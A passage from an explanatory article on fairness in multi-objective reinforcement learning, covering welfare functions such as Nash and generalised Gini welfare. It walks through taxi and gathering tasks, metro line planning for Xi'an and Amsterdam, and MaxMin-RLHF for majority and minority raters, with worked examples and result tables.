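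- No memory: the agent uses the estimates from Welfare Q-Learning but ignores past rewards when it chooses an action.
- Alternation: the agent learns a separate policy for each objective and switches between them after a fixed number of steps. They searched for the best interval, which was 227 steps in the taxi task.

In the taxi task, Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total. The weighted sum had the highest total and the lowest Nash welfare, even with the best weights. Fan and colleagues explain that no set of weights led the taxi to make deliveries on every route. The weighted sum favoured the routes where the origin and destination were closest together.

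The weights fail for the same reason as in the earlier example of six hours of work. Suppose a delivery takes 20 steps on a short route and 50 on a long one, including the drive back. In 10,000 steps, maximizing a weighted sum gives either 500 short deliveries or 200 long ones, unless the two tie. Maximizing Nash welfare gives 250 short deliveries and 100 long ones, 30% fewer in total than serving only the short route. If every delivery is worth the same and passengers on the long route have another way to travel, the company has a good reason to serve only the short route.

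Alternation came close to Welfare Q-Learning in the taxi task, because serving one route for a while and then another is a good strategy there. It also learned quickly, but the search for the best interval took extra computation. The agent without memory did worse than Welfare Q-Learning on both Nash welfare and the total. To serve every route, it essentially has to drive one large loop, whereas an agent with memory can make several deliveries on one route before moving to the next. This comparison doesn't show how well the best policy without memory would do, because the memoryless agent reused estimates from another algorithm.

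Welfare Q-Learning also learned more slowly when there were more routes. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because each new route adds another entry to every vector in the table. They don't know whether every algorithm for this problem would slow down in the same way.

In the second environment, the agent collects gold, gems and swords that appear and disappear at random on a 5-by-5 grid. Welfare Q-Learning again had the highest Nash welfare. With the weighted sum, the agent reached a reasonable total but largely ignored one type of resource. Alternation had a total close to Welfare Q-Learning's but a lower Nash welfare, because an agent that pursues one resource at a time passes up others nearby.

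When all three resources were worth the same, the weighted-sum agent tended to neglect swords. Fan and colleagues then raised a sword's value to 50, and the agent collected swords and ignored gems instead. The Nash agent's mix of resources hardly changed, as expected, because the Nash rule's ranking doesn't depend on the units.

Whether this stability is an advantage depends on what the new value means. If someone has only changed the unit, the agent should behave as before. But if swords have become five times as useful, only the weighted-sum agent responds. A designer who wants the Nash agent to collect more swords has to put a larger weight on the logarithm of the sword score.

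Nash welfare also has no useful value when a score is negative, so Fan and colleagues considered only policies whose accumulated rewards are never negative. A designer whose objectives measure costs or damage would first have to choose a new zero point for them.

### Near-optimal policies for a few objectives

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) presents an algorithm with the guarantee that Welfare Q-Learning lacks. The paper illustrates the problem with a taxi that has three steps left before it must recharge. The taxi can give rides in neighbourhood A, where it starts, or spend a step driving to neighbourhood B. The Pareto-optimal totals for rides in A and B are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2).

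No weights select (1, 1), just as none select the middle treasures in Deep Sea Treasure. Choosing (3, 0) with probability 0.4 and (0, 2) with probability 0.6 gives higher expected totals of (1.2, 1.2), but each run leaves one neighbourhood without a ride, so the expected Nash welfare is 0.

Peng and colleagues' algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), works backwards from the end of the run. With no steps left, the value of a situation is the welfare of the rewards accumulated so far. With one step left, the algorithm selects the action with the highest expected value for each combination of state and possible accumulated total. It repeats this for two steps, then three, back to the start. In the earlier example with past rewards of (0, 10), RAVI finds the path to (10, 10). It also gives the coin toss its correct value of 0, because it applies the welfare function to each final total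 before averaging.

The number of possible totals would be enormous, so RAVI rounds each total down to a multiple of a fixed size α. If the welfare function is smooth, meaning that small changes in reward cause only small changes in welfare, a fine enough rounding brings the policy as close to the best as the designer wants. The running time is proportional to

(number of states)² × (number of actions) × (T/α)ᵈ

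where T is the number of steps and d the number of objectives. With 100 steps and α = 1, the last factor is 10,000 for two objectives and 10 billion for five. This is also why the algorithm doesn't contradict the hardness result, which allows the number of users to grow with the problem.

Peng and colleagues tested RAVI on a 15-by-15 version of the taxi task with runs of 100 steps. The table shows the average Nash welfare. "Alternation" here means switching between policies the agent computed from a known model of the environment.

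| Method | 2 routes | 3 routes | 4 routes | 5 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVI | 7.56 | 5.00 | 2.19 | 2.31 |
| Welfare Q-Learning | 5.34 | 2.80 | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| Alternation | 6.41 | 3.46 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alternation failed with five routes because it gave each route a fixed 20 steps. Peng and colleagues used only equal weights for the weighted sum, so its scores of 0 are weaker evidence than Fan and colleagues' result.

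RAVI did not always score highest. With two routes and maximin as the welfare function, its average minimum was 3.00, compared with 4.07 for alternation. The rounding was coarser than the guarantee requires, so RAVI's policies could be much worse than the best possible. With five routes, the policy it computed for maximin had an average minimum of 1.70. That policy would score at least 1.70 on the p-mean with p = −10, because a p-mean is never below the lowest score. But the policy RAVI computed for this p-mean scored only 1.02.

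RAVI also needs to know how the environment responds to each action. Peng and colleagues describe a second algorithm that learns this first and has a similar guarantee, but they tested only RAVI, and only in environments without randomness. They suggest that a neural network could extend the approach to larger problems if it receives the accumulated rewards as input.

*Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, by Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, presents a method that also maximises expected welfare. It draws on distributional reinforcement learning, where an agent estimates the whole distribution of its future rewards instead of only the average. The agent can then distinguish a sure (5, 5) from an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10).

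### FairDICE and learning from recorded data

All of these learning agents have to experiment, which is a problem when mistakes harm people. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a record of past decisions, such as doctors' treatment choices and their results. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe *FairDICE* as the first offline method that directly maximises a concave welfare function. It applies that function to the objectives' expected totals, so a policy can count as fair even if every run favours somebody.

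The record says little about actions that people rarely took, so FairDICE penalises policies that depart from it. The algorithm maximises

u(k₁) + u(k₂) + … + u(kₙ) − β × (departure from the recorded behaviour)

where k₁ to kₙ are the expected totals, u is the logarithm for Nash welfare, and β sets the strength of the penalty. During training, FairDICE also learns a weight for each objective. At the optimum this weight equals the slope of u, which is 1/kᵢ for Nash welfare, so an objective with a low total has a large weight.

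Kim, Lee and colleagues use an example with two actions to compare these weights with fixed ones. The first action yields (1, 4) and the second yields (3, 1). Without a penalty, the policy with the highest Nash welfare takes the first action about 58% of the time, for expected totals of (1.83, 2.75). The corresponding weights are 1/1.83, or 0.545, and 1/2.75, or 0.364. If a designer fixes these weights and maximises the weighted sum, the two actions score

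0.545 × 1 + 0.364 × 4 = 2.0 and 0.545 × 3 + 0.364 × 1 = 2.0

Every policy is then optimal, including one that always takes the same action. This kind of tie occurs on any straight stretch of a Pareto front.

The penalty breaks the tie. Suppose the recorded decisions used the first action 70% of the time and β is 1. The best policy then uses it 66% of the time, and the learned weights are 0.596 and 0.335. Maximising the weighted sum with these weights held fixed and the same penalty gives the same policy. Kim, Lee and colleagues prove that this holds in general, because the penalty makes the objective curved enough to have only one best policy.

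This result supports the weighted sum, since the right fixed weights can produce the fair policy whenever such a penalty is present. But the designer doesn't know those weights in advance, so she has to search for them by training a policy for each combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of objectives. FairDICE avoids the search by learning one extra number per objective.

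In one test, an agent moves through four rooms with three goals, and each goal has its own reward. The training data came from 300 runs of an agent that moved at random. Jain's index in the table measures how equal the three scores are. It is 1 when all three are equal and 1/3 when two of them are zero.

| Policy | Total | Jain's index | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded random behaviour | 0.024 | 0.710 | −16.10 |
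| FairDICE maximising the sum | 0.086 | 0.500 | −17.33 |
| FairDICE maximising Nash welfare | 0.082 | 0.996 | −10.77 |

The policy that maximised the sum favoured the nearest goal. Maximising Nash welfare made the three scores almost equal and lowered the total by only about 5%.

Kim, Lee and colleagues also used recorded data from simulated robots with objectives such as speed and energy efficiency. They compared FairDICE with three methods that take a set of weights as input, and they tried 30 sets of weights on each of five tasks with two objectives. FairDICE matched or exceeded the best Nash welfare that the other methods reached with any of those sets. In a task with three objectives, its scores were close to or better than the Pareto front that the other methods reached with 50 sets of weights.

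The method doesn't work for welfare functions that aren't concave, and its results depend on the quality of the data and the choice of β. If β is too low, the policy can lead to situations that the data doesn't cover. *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), a replication study, extends the tests to 100 objectives, image inputs, data biased towards one objective, and negative rewards. It reports unpredictable behaviour that undermines using FairDICE without tuning its settings. Tuning is difficult offline because the designer can't try each policy to see how well it does.

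### Several agents delivering to different households

In the task that Chouaki and colleagues study, several delivery agents must share the work as well as serve every objective. They deliver a limited supply of resources to different types of household. Each type should receive the same proportion of the supply in every run, so the agents maximise the expected Nash welfare.

Each agent learns its own policy and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Its action depends on its observations and on the rewards accumulated so far. After each run, the agent adjusts its policy using the Nash welfare of the fleet's totals. In one version, each agent has access to the rewards of the whole fleet, which often wouldn't be available in practice. In the other, it has access only to the rewards from its own deliveries.

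Chouaki and colleagues compared these versions with a central controller that directs every agent, and with a simpler approach that assigns one type of household to each agent. They report that their method was as fair as the central controller and did better than the simpler approach. The version that used only an agent's own rewards was more efficient than, and as fair as, the version that used the fleet's rewards. Their extended abstract gives no numbers for these results.

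The more efficient version works only if the designers can divide the fleet's rewards among the agents. Chouaki and colleagues also list the amount of training data and credit assignment as open difficulties. When a household type goes without supplies, it is hard to determine which agent's actions were responsible.

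## Planning transport lines for districts of unequal demand

Unlike a taxi, which can later serve a route it neglected, a metro line stays where the city builds it. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, trained agents to plan such lines in simulations of Xi'an and Amsterdam. They divided each city into square cells and sorted the cells by average house price into between two and ten equally sized groups. Each group is one objective, scored by the percentage of the group's travel demand that the new line satisfies.

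The simulation divides Xi'an into 841 cells and Amsterdam into 1,645 smaller ones. The agent always starts in the same cell and extends the line to one of the eight neighbouring cells at each step, for 20 steps in Xi'an and 10 in Amsterdam. The demand figures for Xi'an come from a month of location data from 25 million mobile phones. Amsterdam had no such data, so the researchers estimated the number of trips from population, distance and how often people visit each area.

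Michailidis and colleagues argue that setting every group's weight before training, as a weighted sum requires, can exclude lines the designer would have preferred. Their agent instead learns a list of lines for people to choose from. There may be too many Pareto-optimal lines for the list to include them all. For example, suppose a planner makes three decisions, worth 1, 2 and 4 points, and gives the points from each to one of two groups. The eight possible results run from (0, 7) to (7, 0), and all are Pareto-optimal. With ten decisions, each worth twice the one before, there are 1,024.

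### Lorenz dominance

Lorenz dominance shortens the list by removing needlessly unequal results. The comparison uses running totals of each result's scores, sorted from lowest to highest. The first running total is the lowest score, the second is the sum of the two lowest, and the last is the sum of all the scores. One result Lorenz-dominates another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher.

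| Scores | Sorted | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5) | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 10, 15 |
| (9, 5, 1) | 1, 5, 9 | 1, 6, 15 |
| (5, 5, 4) | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 9, 14 |

So (5, 5, 5) Lorenz-dominates (9, 5, 1), although neither Pareto-dominates the other. Lorenz dominance doesn't rank (5, 5, 4) against (9, 5, 1), because the first two running totals are higher for (5, 5, 4) but the last is lower, at 14 instead of 15.

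Any Pigou-Dalton transfer produces a result that dominates the original. Moving 3 points from the first group to the second turns (8, 0) into (5, 3), and the running totals rise from (0, 8) to (3, 8). In the example with ten decisions, all 1,024 results have the same total, so only the two most equal ones, (511, 512) and (512, 511), remain undominated. In other problems, the Lorenz front (the set of results that no other result dominates) can still be very large.

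A very unequal result can also stay on the Lorenz front if its total is high enough. Michailidis and colleagues give the example of (8, 0) and (3, 4), whose running totals, counted from the worse-off group, are (0, 8) and (3, 7). Neither dominates the other, so a line that gives one group nothing stays on the front.

They also provide a parameter λ for planners who want a less strict comparison. It mixes the sorted scores with the running totals:

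λ × (sorted scores) + (1 − λ) × (running totals)

At λ = 0 this is Lorenz dominance. At λ = 1 it compares only the sorted scores, so (4, 2), sorted as (2, 4), dominates (1, 3) because it is higher in both places. At intermediate values, a more equal result needs a larger gain in the total to remove a less equal one. For example, (6, 5, 5), with a total of 16, dominates (9, 5, 1), with a total of 15, when λ is at most 0.25. At higher values of λ, both stay on the list.

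### Generalised Gini welfare

Generalised Gini welfare, the weighted sum of the sorted scores, gives each result a single number, so it can also rank results that Lorenz dominance leaves open. With weights of 0.5 on the lowest score, 0.3 on the middle one and 0.2 on the highest, the two results score

(9, 5, 1): 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.8
(5, 5, 4): 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.5

The second result ranks higher, although its total is 14 instead of 15.

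The same welfare can be written in terms of the running totals L₁, L₂ and L₃:

(w₁ − w₂)L₁ + (w₂ − w₃)L₂ + w₃L₃

In this example the formula is 0.2L₁ + 0.1L₂ + 0.2L₃, which again gives 3.8 and 4.5. Since the weights are positive and decreasing, every multiplier in the formula is positive. A result that Lorenz-dominates another therefore has a higher Gini welfare for any such weights. When neither dominates, the ranking depends on the weights. Here (5, 5, 4) ranks higher if 3w₁ exceeds 4w₃, that is, if the largest weight is more than a third larger than the smallest.

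The average and the minimum are the two limits of this family. As the weights approach 1/3 each, the welfare approaches the average score, which is 5 for (9, 5, 1) and 4.67 for (5, 5, 4). As the weights approach 1, 0 and 0, the welfare approaches the lowest score, which is 1 for (9, 5, 1) and 4 for (5, 5, 4).

Unlike Nash welfare, the rule works with negative scores. Adding the same number to every group's score raises the welfare of every result by that number, so the ranking of the results doesn't change.

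### What sorting changes

Suppose the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are fixed for groups A, B and C. Then (9, 5, 1) scores 6.2 and (1, 5, 9) scores 3.8, so a line that neglects C ranks far above one that neglects A. With sorted weights, where the largest weight goes to the group with the lowest value, both score 3.8, and no group always gets the smallest weight.

Siddique and colleagues also write the rule as the lowest weighted sum across every possible order of assigning the weights to the groups. For (9, 5, 1), the six orders give sums from 3.8 to 6.2, so the Gini welfare is 3.8. A planner who maximises Gini welfare is therefore maximising a weighted sum under the least favourable order of the weights.

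A group's weight changes when its rank changes. If the scores are (4, 5, 9), each extra point for the first group adds 0.5 to the welfare until that group reaches 5. After that, the second group is the worst off, and the next point for the first group adds only 0.3. The weights depend only on rank, not on the gaps between scores, so the lowest group has the same weight in (20, 21, 22) as in (1, 21, 50), whereas Nash welfare would give it far more weight in the second case.

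Sorting also doesn't guarantee anything to a group that is hard to serve. In the earlier example of six hours of work, each hour adds either 5 units to the first objective or 1 unit to the second. With a weight of 0.7 on the lower score and 0.3 on the higher, an hour spent on the second objective adds 0.7 to the weighted sum but forgoes 1.5 from the first. The best allocation is therefore (30, 0), the same as for the equal-weight sum. It changes only when the weight on the lower score exceeds 5/6, and then it jumps to (5, 5). Nash welfare selects (15, 3), which Gini welfare selects only in a tie. A planner who uses the Gini rule could therefore leave a remote district with no service unless the weights favor the lowest scores strongly enough.

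### Results in Xi'an and Amsterdam

Michailidis and colleagues call their learner a Lorenz Conditioned Network (LCN). The network receives the line's current position, the number of steps left and a desired score for each group, and outputs probabilities for the next move. During training, the LCN draws lines, stores them with their scores, and learns to imitate them. It then repeats the process with desired scores slightly higher than those the best lines achieved. Because its memory is small, it discards the lines furthest from the Lorenz front and those too similar to others.

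The experiments compared LCN with two other learners. The first, a Pareto Conditioned Network (PCN), works in the same way but keeps the lines closest to the Pareto front. The second, GPI-LS, learns policies for many weighted sums. Each learner trained for at most 30,000 steps, and the results are averages over five runs.

One of the measures, Sen welfare, is the sum of the groups' scores multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all scores are equal. For (9, 5, 1), the Gini coefficient is 0.36 and Sen welfare is 9.7. For (5, 5, 4), they are 0.05 and 13.3. With three groups, Sen welfare ranks results the same way as generalised Gini welfare with weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. The table shows normalised Sen welfare and the hypervolume of each learner's list, the measure of coverage used earlier for Deep Sea Treasure.

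| Measure | Learner | 2 groups | 6 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, Xi'an | PCN | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| | LCN | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Sen welfare, Xi'an | PCN | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| | LCN | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Gini coefficient, Xi'an | PCN | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| | LCN | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Sen welfare, Amsterdam | PCN | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| | LCN | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
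| Gini coefficient, Amsterdam | PCN | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| | LCN | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

LCN's higher Sen welfare is expected, because its training favours lines that do well on such a measure. The hypervolume is a harder test for LCN because it doesn't reward equality. In Xi'an, PCN had the higher hypervolume with up to four groups, and LCN had the higher one with five or more. Another measure is the best weighted sum that each list offers, averaged over many sets of weights. LCN did better than PCN on this measure in Xi'an only with more than six groups.

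They attribute this to the size of the Pareto front. PCN's list had fewer than ten policies when there were up to three groups, but more than sixty when there were ten, and a network has trouble learning so many at once. LCN's list stayed below ten policies.

The figures also suggest that LCN's lines were more equal than PCN's and had a higher total. Dividing Sen welfare by one minus the Gini coefficient gives a rough estimate of the total. With ten groups in Xi'an, this is 0.81/0.70, or about 1.16, for LCN and 0.43/0.54, or about 0.80, for PCN. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the total is lost by making lines fairer, because PCN isn't designed to find the line with the highest total.

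GPI-LS did much worse than PCN and LCN in Xi'an, where its Sen welfare with six groups was 0.20. This is weak evidence against weighted sums, because earlier experiments with GPI-LS on larger problems used more than 200,000 training steps. GPI-LS also did better than the other two with four groups in Amsterdam, where its Sen welfare was 0.47, compared with 0.42 for PCN and 0.45 for LCN.

To deal with results such as (8, 0), Michailidis and colleagues tested two variants that evaluate stored lines by their distance from a single target. The first takes the highest total of any stored line and divides it equally among the groups, so (8, 0) would give a target of (4, 4). The second uses the average of all the lines on the Lorenz front. In Xi'an, the first variant had the highest Sen welfare with two groups, at 0.97, but fell to 0.56 with ten. The second reached 0.80 with ten groups, about the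 same as the original LCN.

As expected, low values of λ gave higher Sen welfare and a smaller hypervolume than high values. Two lines that started from the same cell, one planned with λ = 0 and the other with λ = 1, went in a similar direction but had stations in different places.

### Can a weighted sum find the same policies?

Siddique and colleagues train agents directly on generalised Gini welfare. They also claim that weighted sums are in principle enough to find the fair policies, because the convex coverage set always includes a policy with the highest Gini welfare. This set contains every policy that has the highest weighted total for at least one set of weights. They extend the claim to other concave, piecewise linear welfare functions, whose graphs consist of flat pieces.

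The claim holds if the agent can choose between policies at random and only expected scores matter, because every best point then maximises some weighted sum. Without randomisation it can fail, as in the earlier example with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), where no weighted sum selects the third option. Gini welfare with a weight of 0.7 on the lower score and 0.3 on the higher does select it, since its welfare is 0.45 and that of the other two is 0.3.

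The published proof omits this condition. It fixes one order of the weights and finds a policy in the set that is best for that order. In the example, a weight of 0.7 on the first objective favours (1, 0), which scores 0.7. But the Gini welfare of (1, 0) is only 0.3, because the sorted rule puts the larger weight on the objective that scores 0.

Michailidis and colleagues consider only policies without randomness, so weighted sums may miss the fairest transport line. A coin toss between two lines would still leave one district without a line.

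Siddique and colleagues present three algorithms that extend Envelope, an existing method for training one network to maximise weighted sums for many sets of weights.

- F-MDQ replaces the weighted sum with generalised Gini welfare when it compares actions.
- FN-MDQ also receives the rewards accumulated so far, like the taxi with a memory.
- FNS-MDQ also chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that it learns.

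The new methods were tested on three simulated tasks. In the first, the agent manages two endangered species, sea otters and the abalones they eat, and each species' population density is an objective. In the second, it gathers gold, gems and stones on a grid, where a stone is worth 0.4 and the others are worth 1. In the third, an online store decides which of seven products to advertise. The new methods had the highest Gini welfare in all three tasks. They also usually had the smallest differences between objectives, although FNS-MDQ's differences were larger in the gathering task because it collected more in total.

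The table shows the hypervolume for the three new methods, Envelope, and the two learners from the transport study. Each column has its own scale.

| Method | Species | Gathering | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 1.81 | 11.69 | 10.17 |
| GPI-LS | 2.82 | 7.33 | 10.44 |
| Envelope | 2.35 | 17.51 | 10.55 |
| F-MDQ | 2.22 | 16.92 | 10.45 |
| FN-MDQ | 2.34 | 20.38 | 10.51 |
| FNS-MDQ | 2.91 | 24.40 | 10.62 |

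Comparing Envelope with F-MDQ best shows the effect of the welfare function, because F-MDQ mainly changes how the agent compares actions. F-MDQ's hypervolume was slightly lower than Envelope's in every task, but by less than the reported uncertainty. Memory and randomisation account for the gains in the gathering task. In the advertising task, the differences between the methods are too small to mean much.

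### Weights, scales and group sizes

Someone still has to choose the sorted weights, and one way is to treat them as exchange rates. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a planner accepts a loss of up to 2.5 points for the best-off group to gain 1 point for the worst-off. A city council can debate that number more easily than a formula. Siddique and colleagues instead train one network for many sets of weights, so that users can choose afterwards. Michailidis and colleagues avoid weights, but someone still has to choose λ and then pick a line from the list.

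Planners also can't use sorted weights to favour a particular group. Siddique and colleagues tested their agents with weights of (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), as if one user cared more about otters and another about abalones. Under their definition, the larger weight always goes to the lower score, so the two settings describe the same rule. A city that wants to favour a district for a reason other than its low score, such as a promise to its residents, would have to add a separate weight or a guaranteed minimum.

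The rule also assumes that the scores of different districts are comparable. Percentages put every district on a scale from 0 to 100, but a percentage point may represent many more trips in one district than in another. Suppose district A makes 10,000 trips a day and district B makes 1,000. A line that serves 20% of A's trips and 10% of B's carries 2,100 trips. Another that serves 12% and 30% carries 1,500. The percentages add up to 30 for the first line and 42 for the second, so even an unweighted sum of percentages favours the line that carries fewer trips. If every trip matters equally, the planner should add up trips, and the first line is better.

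One argument for percentages is that counting trips favours districts where people already travel a lot. The phone data from Xi'an record the trips people made, not those they would make if a line existed. Percentages reduce this bias but don't remove it, since a badly connected district may have little recorded demand to satisfy. If the score counts only the new line, a district that existing lines already serve well can also appear to be the worst off. Scoring the whole network avoids this and allows one line to serve the north and a later one the south, instead of forcing every line to wind through all the groups.

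Under Sen welfare, the choice of line can depend on whether the planner sorts districts or residents by score. Suppose one resident lives in a small district with a score of 10, and nine live in a large district with a score of 40. A different line would change the scores to 20 and 35. If the planner sorts the two districts, the lower score gets a weight of 0.75 and the higher score 0.25, so the change raises welfare from 17.5 to 23.75. If the planner sorts the ten residents, the worst-off resident gets a weight of 0.19 and the other nine together get 0.81, so the change lowers welfare from 34.3 to 32.15.

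Michailidis and colleagues reduce this problem by giving each group the same number of cells, but cells can have different populations. A group's average can also hide a cell that the line doesn't serve. Using more groups reveals more of these differences but makes an equal result harder to reach. In Amsterdam, LCN's Gini coefficient rose from 0.03 with two groups to 0.57 with ten, probably in part because a line with only ten steps can't serve ten groups well.

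## Training a language model on the preferences of a majority and a minority

Developers of language models often pool judgements from many people and fit a single score to all of them, without first sorting the people into groups as the transport planner does with districts. A minority can then lose most of its influence even though nobody chose a small weight for it.

### From comparisons to a reward

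The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model on good example answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a score r. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the scores predict the raters' choices as follows:

chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

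If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. In the last step, the developers adjust the language model to maximise its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

A single score can't represent raters who disagree. Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from a group that prefers answer 1 with probability 0.9, and 20% come from a group that prefers it with probability 0.1. In the pooled data, answer 1 wins 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so its reward is about 1.05 points higher than answer 2's. The rewards would be the same if every rater preferred answer 1 with probability 0.74.

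### What the minority loses

In the first experiment of *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews using conflicting preferences from a simulated majority and minority. The majority provided 80% of the comparisons and always preferred the more positive text. The minority provided the other 20% and always preferred the shorter text. After training on a single reward learned from all the comparisons, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews, but they were longer than the minority wanted.

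They then tested reward models on two groups of raters whose preferences differ, and varied how many raters came from each group. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted which answer a rater preferred. The last column is the average of the two groups, weighted by their shares of the raters.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Weighted accuracy |
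|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When majority raters outnumber minority raters 10 to 1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. Most of this loss of accuracy has already occurred at 2 to 1, when the minority is still a third of the raters. A developer could easily miss the problem, because testing the reward model on the same mix of raters gives an accuracy of about 69% at 10 to 1, no worse than with equal groups.

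Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a lower limit on what a group loses. They define the alignment gap as the difference between the score a group could get from a model trained only on its own reward and the score it gets from the model trained on the pooled reward. Both scores include the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their theorem has the form

alignment gap ≥ K × ε(1 − η) / β²

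where η is the group's share of the comparisons, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, β is the strength of the penalty, and K depends on the reward model and the training problem. A strong penalty makes the limit smaller because it keeps every model close to the starting point.

As a group shrinks from half of the raters to one in eleven, the factor 1 − η rises from 0.5 to 0.91. The limit therefore grows by a factor of about 1.8, and it could at most double, however small the group. The paper's outline of the proof squares the difference between the two rewards, which would give ε²(1 − η)² instead, and the limit would then grow by a factor of about 3.3.

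Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it is not specific to pooled rewards. If two groups want different answers to the same prompt, no single model can be best for both, so even a model trained with maximin has an alignment gap for at least one of them. Only separate models, or a model that is given the user's group, could close both gaps. The theorem shows that a pooled reward leaves an alignment gap for distinctive groups, but it does not show that another rule for training a single model would leave a smaller one.

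### Clustering the raters and training on the worst-off group

To apply maximin, the developers need a separate reward for each group. If they don't know who belongs to which group, Chakraborty and colleagues use a form of expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between guessing the groups and fitting the rewards:

1. Start with as many reward models as there are supposed to be groups.
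2. Assign each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices together.
3. Refit each reward model to the raters assigned to it, and return to step 2 until the process settles.

Suppose a rater has made three choices. One reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the other gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.336 and 0.12, so the rater joins the first model's group. Grouping raters this way requires a record of who made each comparison, which a pooled reward does not.

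At each training step, the algorithm then estimates every group's expected reward under the current language model, finds the group with the lowest, and updates the model to raise that group's reward, again with a penalty for moving too far. With GPT-2, this produced reviews that were both positive and short.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and three datasets, P1, P2 and P3. Each has two groups, A and B, with different preferences. After four rounds, the clustering had put every rater in the right group. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original Tulu2-7B when GPT-4 judged them by each group's preferences. The ratios refer to single-reward models, with group A as the majority.

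| Group | Maximin | 1:1 | 2:1 | 6:1 | 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1A | 57.50% | 56.00% | 57.78% | 54.81% | 55.11% |
| P1B | 60.00% | 51.97% | 44.00% | 48.00% | 45.08% |
| P2A | 54.50% | 53.73% | 55.55% | 52.14% | 53.96% |
| P2B | 56.00% | 54.00% | 51.72% | 49.40% | 45.98% |
| P3A | 57.78% | 55.85% | 55.56% | 58.06% | 56.00% |
| P3B | 55.56% | 52.62% | 48.89% | 46.67% | 45.00% |

At 10:1, all three minorities have win rates of about 45%, so they would have been better off with the original model. With maximin, their win rates are between 55% and 60%. The majority did better without maximin in three cases (P1A and P2A at 2:1, and P3A at 6:1), by about one percentage point at most.

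That difference is too small to mean much, because the test used only 50 prompts, so one prompt changes a win rate by about 2 points. The minority's gains at 10:1 are more credible, because they are 10 to 15 points and appear in all three datasets. But GPT-4 simulated the raters, following a written preference for each group, and also judged the results. Real raters within a group disagree with one another, which makes them harder to cluster.

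The comparison at 10:1 may also overstate maximin's benefit. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the clustering only for an even mix of 60 raters, so the maximin model may have learned from many more minority raters than the 10:1 model did. The comparison with the 1:1 model is fairer, and there maximin raised group B's win rate by 8, 2 and 2.9 points in the three datasets and group A's by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

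### Pooling is not the same as adding up utilities

These results are evidence against pooling, but a pooled reward doesn't represent the sum of the raters' utilities. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a pooled reward corresponds more closely to the Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to another random candidate answer to the same prompt. With unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, the fitted rewards rank the answers by their Borda scores.

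The reward model fits best when each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share, which is its Borda score. All answers face the same pool of opponents, so an answer's predicted share rises with its reward. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

The Borda count differs from simple majority rule. Suppose 60% of raters rank answer A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average win rate is 70% and it gets the highest reward. The minority's favourite wins because the majority ranks it second. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda is usually criticised because it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

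The result also depends on which answers are in the pool. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would win by 60% to 40%. A would also win if the pool contained three rephrasings of it as well, and raters chose between the versions at random. Each version of A would then score 54% and B would score 52%, because B loses to every version of A 60% of the time. This is a practical problem because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer.

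Many developers reduce the raters' choices to a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted reward then ranks answers by how many of these votes they win. In the example, A wins both its votes and comes first, and the result would be the same if the 40% had never voted.

The theorem helps to interpret the GPT-2 experiment as well. Its simulated raters always preferred the more positive or the shorter text, so a text's Borda score was

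0.8 × (share of texts that are less positive) + 0.2 × (share of texts that are longer)

This is a weighted sum of ranks, in which moving up 10 percentage points in positivity offsets moving down 40 in brevity. Brevity still has some weight, so the minority's small share doesn't fully explain why the reviews became too long. Another reason may be that a longer review can easily sound more positive. But a review can be both short and positive, which made it easier for maximin to satisfy both groups.

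### Aiming at the true average

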